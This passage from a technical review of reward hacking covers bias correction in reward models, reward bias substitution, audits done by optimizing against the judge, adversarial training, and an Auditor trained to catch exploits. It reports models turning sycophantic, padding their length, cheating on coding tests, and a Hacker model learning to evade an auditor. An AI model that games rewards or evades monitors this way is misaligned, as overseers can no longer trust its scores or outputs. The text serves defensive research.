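A similar case occurred outside the study of judges. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal,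 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This is only an analogy, because OpenAI combined changes to a training process, not surface features of a response. Its account also gives no measurements of each change alone and in combination, so the sycophancy could have come mostly from one change whose harm the tests missed. Before release, OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

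## Correcting one bias at a time versus testing the judge as a whole

Developers usually correct a judge one bias at a time. They notice that it favors long answers, add a length penalty, and move on to the next complaint. This is slow if the judge has many small biases. For the judge with 400 independent surface features and a sensitivity of 0.02 points to each, removing ten of those sensitivities leaves 97.5% of their sum and 98.7% of their norm (the square root of the summed squares). An optimizer that uses 2 nats on the bias term then gains 0.79 points instead of 0.80. A developer would have to correct 300 features to halve the original gain.

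Correcting one bias at a time helps more when the biases are unequal. If a judge has one sensitivity of 0.2 and a hundred of 0.02, removing the largest cuts the standard deviation of the bias term by 29%. It helps less when the features are correlated. Suppose every pair of the 400 features has a correlation of 0.01, and a developer perfectly corrects the judge's bias toward ten of them. At the same KL penalty, each of those ten features still moves 78% as far under optimization as before, because it is correlated with the 390 features that the judge still rewards.

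### Why an audit cannot confirm a correction

Removing one bias can also shift the optimizer onto another, so that quality stays the same or falls. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that no score computed from the audit distribution can rule it out, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response.

The proof uses three normally distributed features. Call them length, stated confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The judge's score is their plain sum,

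score = length + confidence + quality

so the judge has two biases, each of size 1. In the audit distribution the three features are independent. The auditor finds the length bias and subtracts it, which leaves confidence + quality. On the audited responses this looks like a clear improvement: length no longer affects the score, and the score's correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

But the result of training depends on how the features are correlated in the reference policy's responses, which may differ from the audited ones. By the earlier formula m = Σε/β, optimization shifts average quality by the covariance between quality and the score, divided by β. That covariance is 1 plus the correlation between length and quality before the correction, and exactly 1 after it. So if the reference policy's longer responses tend to be better, the mistaken reward for length was raising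 quality, and the correction removes that gain. If they tend to be worse, the correction helps. The same rule applies to confidence. The table shows four reference policies, with β set to 1.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
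| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The judge, the correction and the audited responses are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too.

The word "substitution" fits this example poorly. In the third row, the average confidence of the optimized responses falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the optimizer exploits the second bias less. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as substitution, whether it rises or falls. The proof also holds if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5. Confidence then rises from 0.5 to 1.0 while quality falls, and the optimizer has moved from one bias to another.

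The theorem applies only when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses. If they are the same and the auditor knows β, the auditor can predict the outcome of training by weighting each audited response by exp(score/β). This works only for light optimization. With normally distributed scores, reweighting to a policy K nats from the reference divides the effective number of responses by exp(2K), so 10,000 audited responses count as about 180 at 2 nats, and a billion count as about two at 10 nats.

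A benchmark that reports only ranking accuracy also misses changes in the spread of the scores, which affect training. Halving every score, for example, leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction usually changes the spread, and sometimes increases it. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing a sensitivity of 0.5 raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2, because the removed term had been offsetting the others. If the audited responses come from the reference policy, training at the same β would then move the model 60% further in nats.

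The correction can depend on which responses the auditor chose. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a judge that rewards both a feature and its square. When the feature averages zero in the audited responses, the estimated sensitivity is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers quality after training by 0.10. When the average is −1.5, the estimate is −1.4, and subtracting it raises quality by 0.14.

A companion theorem shows that an auditor can always identify the outcome by optimizing one policy against the original judge and another against the corrected judge, then comparing the two policies' average quality and their averages on every spurious feature. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these averages, so the theorem's practical lesson is that someone has to run the optimization. The theorem assumes that the auditor can measure true quality and knows which features are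 spurious.

If quality falls after the full correction, partial corrections can help explain why. An auditor can subtract a quarter or half of the estimated bias and optimize again. If some fraction gives better quality than the uncorrected judge, the full correction was too large. If none does, the judge's reward for the feature was probably helping quality.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

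Lamparth and colleagues also trained a real model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using reinforcement learning against a leading Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
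| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row uses the scale on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence the same as in the original model, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

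It is less clear that the optimizer switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues conclude. Their mechanism is plausible, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave a small model less room to reason, which would be overcorrection rather than a switch to another bias. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models already penalized wordy answers to mathematics problems, so the extra penalty may have corrected a bias that was not there. Penalizing length and stated confidence together would help separate these explanations, because accuracy should recover if confidence was the cause.

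Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to select the best of several responses. One correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On a benchmark of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to all prompts, whereas an optimizer chooses between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left all four newer models with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, it left all five models favoring longer responses within prompts, and the four newer models had stronger correlations than before.

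The effects on quality were mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on general instructions fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' projection method, still improved quality for four of the five reward models. Correcting single biases can therefore work, but the audit statistic didn't distinguish the cases where it worked from those where it did harm.

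In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to confirm that the correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve others reported better quality after optimization but not what happened to other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimization. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized responses, the feature that changed in the length experiment. The corrections did not necessarily fail, since twelve have direct evidence of better outputs, which is what most developers want even if another spurious feature changed.

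Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two reference policies of different origin, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized responses. They acknowledge that a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features. This is a serious gap for a judge with hundreds of weak sensitivities. Suppose a developer corrects ten of the 400 independent features and an optimizer again spends 2 nats on the bias term. Each remaining feature moves by 0.1013 standard deviations instead of 0.1000. An auditor would need about 5 million responses from each policy to detect that change in one feature. Tracking features one at a time in optimized responses therefore has much the same weakness as auditing them one at a time on fixed responses. Measuring average quality avoids this problem because it combines the effects of all the small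 shifts.

### Why the aggregate direction cannot be projected out

Fein and colleagues remove a named bias by projecting its direction out of the last hidden state. Doing the same with the aggregate direction would remove the judge's response to quality along with its biases. The direction in the hidden state that raises the score fastest is the list of output weights w, so projecting it out would give every response the same score. To remove only the biases, a developer would first have to know which part of w reflects bias and which reflects quality, and the weights aren't labeled that way.

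*HARVE* (2026) gets this information from labeled pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. For each type of weakness, it takes the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly and averages the differences between the two responses' hidden states to get one direction. It then subtracts from w some or all of its component along these directions. This requires no retraining and no extra computation when the model is in use, but it can address only the weaknesses for which someone has collected examples.

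The paired examples also need to match in quality. Suppose w has a weight of 1 on quality and 0.4 on a bias, and the two directions are perpendicular. If each exploiting response differs from its partner only in the bias, projection removes the bias completely. Now suppose the exploiting responses are also worse, lower by 1 on quality and higher by 3 on the bias. The reward model scores them higher by 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Projecting out the difference changes the weights to 1.02 and 0.34, so 85% of the bias remains. The edited model scores the good and bad responses equally, and a bad response with slightly more of the bias would again score higher.

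*IR³* (2026) offers several ways to retrain a language model that has learned to exploit its reward. One trains the model only on the clean part of the reward, and another subtracts the exploitable part as a penalty. All of them require the reward to be split into those two parts first.

Fresh human comparisons can supply the split, but only as accurately as they can estimate the weights. In the earlier example of a reward model with 2,500 coefficients and 40,000 training comparisons, the errors formed a vector of length 0.5. A second set of 40,000 comparisons gives an independent estimate with errors of the same size. If the developer subtracts the whole difference between the two estimates as bias, the result is the second estimate, so the error is still 0.5. Subtracting half the difference lowers the error to 0.35, the same as training on all 80,000 comparisons from the start. Any bias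 the human raters hold is in both estimates, so subtracting the difference does not remove it.

### Testing a judge by optimizing against it

An auditor can measure the combined effect of the biases without separating them. They can take a reference policy, optimize it briefly against the judge, and have independent raters rate the responses before and after. If the judge's score rises much more than the independent ratings, the judge is exploitable with that amount of optimization. The optimizer combines the effects of whatever features raise the score, including features nobody listed.

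This can require relatively few ratings. When an optimizer uses 2 nats to raise the whole score of the 400-feature judge, the score rises about 0.30 points more than quality does. If independent ratings use the same scale as the score and have a random error of 2 points, about 370 rated responses from each policy would be enough to detect the gap. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.01, the gap is 1.19 points, and 27 rated responses from each policy would be enough. By comparison, the joint statistical test on edited responses took about 62,000 edits to detect the same judge's biases, though each edit needs only the judge's score, not a human rating.

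Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Ivison and colleagues (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that the reward model that scored highest on the RewardBench benchmark produced the weakest language model when used in training.

Collecting the independent ratings takes the most work, and the rater must not share the judge's biases. If the rater is a language model that shares half of the judge's bias, the measured gap shrinks by half. The judge's and rater's scales also have to match, because a judge that stretches all its scores would show a gap even without bias. An auditor can fit the conversion between the scales on responses from the reference policy.

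A clean result also applies only up to the amount of optimization used in the test. In the additive model the gap is five times as large at 50 nats as at 2, and real judges can do worse. Best-of-n selection stays below 6 nats even with a thousand samples, so a test that uses it gives little evidence about a long training run.

Even a long training run may not expose a judge's serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They then looked for responses that the reward model scored higher than an ordinary response to the same prompt, but that a much larger reference model scored lower. The long run produced such a response on only 8% of prompts. Most of its outputs were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.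 An attack designed to find bad responses succeeded on 99% of the same prompts. A targeted attack therefore gives a better estimate of how far a judge can be exploited than an ordinary run, which estimates only how far ordinary training will exploit it.

Auditors can ask for independent checks throughout training as well as at the end, and it matters which responses they check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programming tasks in which the usual check was easy to cheat and a reliable one took more resources. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same prompt, so cheating is reinforced most strongly when few of the others pass. Li and colleagues therefore used their reliable checks on the prompts with the fewest passing responses. Checking up to a third of the passing responses this way brought cheating close to zero within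 about ten training steps in all three runs. When they checked prompts in random order at the same rate, 36% to 52% of responses late in training still involved cheating, and the method used about twice as many checks.

The penalty mattered as much as the choice of prompts. If a caught cheat received only the reward for failing, every response in a group got the same reward whenever all the passing ones were cheats, so the model had nothing to learn from that group. A harsher penalty pushed the model away from cheating. This method would need some adapting for a learned judge, since essays have no full test suite and a judge's scores rarely divide responses neatly into passes and failures.

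The joint statistical test can also help here if the auditor applies it to the optimized responses instead of the judge. When 2 nats of optimization are applied to the 400-feature judge's whole score, each surface feature moves by only about 0.04 standard deviations. With 500 responses from each policy, that is a little over half a standard error, far too little to notice in any single feature. But the sum of the 400 squared shifts would exceed the test's threshold about 99% of the time. The test needs no human ratings, but it detects changes in style, some of which are improvements. It also requires a list of features, unlike the comparison of score with quality.

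### Adversarial training

A developer who finds that a judge is exploitable can train it on the responses that exploit it. This method, called adversarial training, has made image classifiers harder to fool. It has an advantage over correcting named biases because an adversarial response may differ from an ordinary one in many features at once. In a logistic regression, a pair of responses that differs by five standard deviations along some direction provides 25 times as much information about the judge's sensitivity in that direction as a pair that differs by one, if the outcomes of both comparisons are equally uncertain.

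The difficulty is finding responses that are reliably bad without asking people about each one. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model. They train an attacker, itself a language model, by reinforcement learning with the reward

target's score − λ × second model's score

as long as the target scores the response above the reference policy's average for that prompt. Responses below that average receive a fixed penalty instead. The weight λ is large, between 8 and 12, so the attacker looks mainly for responses that the second model strongly dislikes and that the target still rates above average. With equal weights, the success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

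The method treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this and found that the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign only when it is extreme, so they use it to select examples and do not subtract it from the reward during normal training.

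The attacker targeted three leading reward models of the time, and human raters confirmed most of the failures it found. It produced a worse response with a higher score in 100% of 50 pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. These failures are large and peculiar, so they are weak evidence about how small sensitivities add up, even though missing punctuation is a surface feature.

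To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data in which an ordinary response was marked as better than an adversarial one, then retrained it from scratch. They attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a simulated setting with a known measure of quality, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was more stable training. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, which is further evidence that such a benchmark is a poor measure of exploitability.

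Two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse, probably because the examples were too alike. The most important failure occurs when both reward models overrate the same response, because the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it. The attack can therefore find sensitivities that come from chance errors, provided the two models learned from different comparisons, but it will tend to miss those that both learned from human preferences, such as favoring longer responses.

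Training against one kind of attack may also give little protection against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on reward models and two kinds of search model. Their attacks included misspelled or swapped words, tokens chosen using the model's gradients, and irrelevant sentences inserted into a good response. Defenses built for one attack often failed against others, while combining several defenses gave strong protection and also made the models better at their normal task. Language models trained against reward models with this combined defense exploited them less.

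Tamber and colleagues avoid the need for a second reward model by using alterations that should never improve a text. During training, they penalize the reward model whenever it scores a misspelled or padded version above the original. This is reliable because nobody needs to judge quality case by case, but it works only for edits that are always harmful or useless. Bullet points sometimes improve a text, so the same penalty would teach a judge to reject good formatting. Tamber and colleagues also tested attacks of up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each round, and found that smaller attacks could make reward models look more robust than they were.

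### Adversarial reward auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the Auditor, to recognize responses that exploit the reward model, which they leave unchanged. The Auditor uses the reward model's last hidden state to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a language model that learns to earn high scores while avoiding detection. The two train alternately, and the Auditor keeps training on earlier attacks it missed.

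The Auditor needs both good and bad examples. Good examples are responses that people preferred, confirmed by a separate measure for each task. For bad examples, Beigi and colleagues select Hacker responses that outscore the preferred response by moving the hidden state in an unusual direction. They compare the step from the rejected response to the Hacker's response with the step from the rejected response to the preferred one. They count a large gain in score along a very different direction as exploitation.

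When the game is over, they freeze the Auditor and train a new language model with the reward

score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

When γ is 2, a response the Auditor rates 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%. The formula makes sense only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with other defenses on three tasks. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third row shows the method of Bukharin and colleagues, and the fourth shows retraining the reward model with the Hacker's responses but without the Auditor.

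| Training method | Sycophancy | Response length, tokens | Cheating on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained on Bukharin and colleagues' attacks | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's attacks | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor also kept most of the benefits of training. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 70.4 to 72.8 with the retrained reward models. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond better adversarial examples. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to the Auditor checking every response, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen during the final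 training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it. The policy trained with the Auditor still cheated on 18.4% of the coding tasks, almost five times the original rate.

A more convincing explanation is that the hidden state contains information the score leaves out. Among high-scoring responses, the judge's average scores were 0.91 for genuine ones and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. This is encouraging for a judge with many small biases, because a response that slightly raises hundreds of features could have an ordinary score but an unusual hidden state.

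For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report modest but not negligible error rates of 6.8% for false positives and 8.6% for false negatives. They also report a separation of 0.82 between genuine and exploiting responses. That is too low to match those error rates on the same test, so the rates presumably come from an easier set of responses. Genuine responses lose about a fifth of their reward, and their ranking changes noticeably.

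An Auditor's protection carries over well only to similar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced response length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as well as one trained on length (162). But it reduced cheating on coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on that task reduced it to 19.6%. Exploits spread more easily in the Hacker. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code became more sycophantic, going from 36.2% to 58.7%, without being rewarded for sycophancy. Stopping exploits one at a time looks risky if learning one makes a model more likely to use others.

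The method needs full access to the reward model's hidden states, about 72 hours on eight GPUs, and some care in balancing the two players. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not catch exploits that follow the same direction as human preferences, or that come from flaws in the preference data. This is a large exception because, if people tend to prefer answers with more lists and bold type, adding them moves the hidden state in the preferred direction, and the selection rule is less likely to pick such responses as bad examples. Length is the only surface feature among the three tasks, so whether an Auditor can detect many weak features moving together remains untested.
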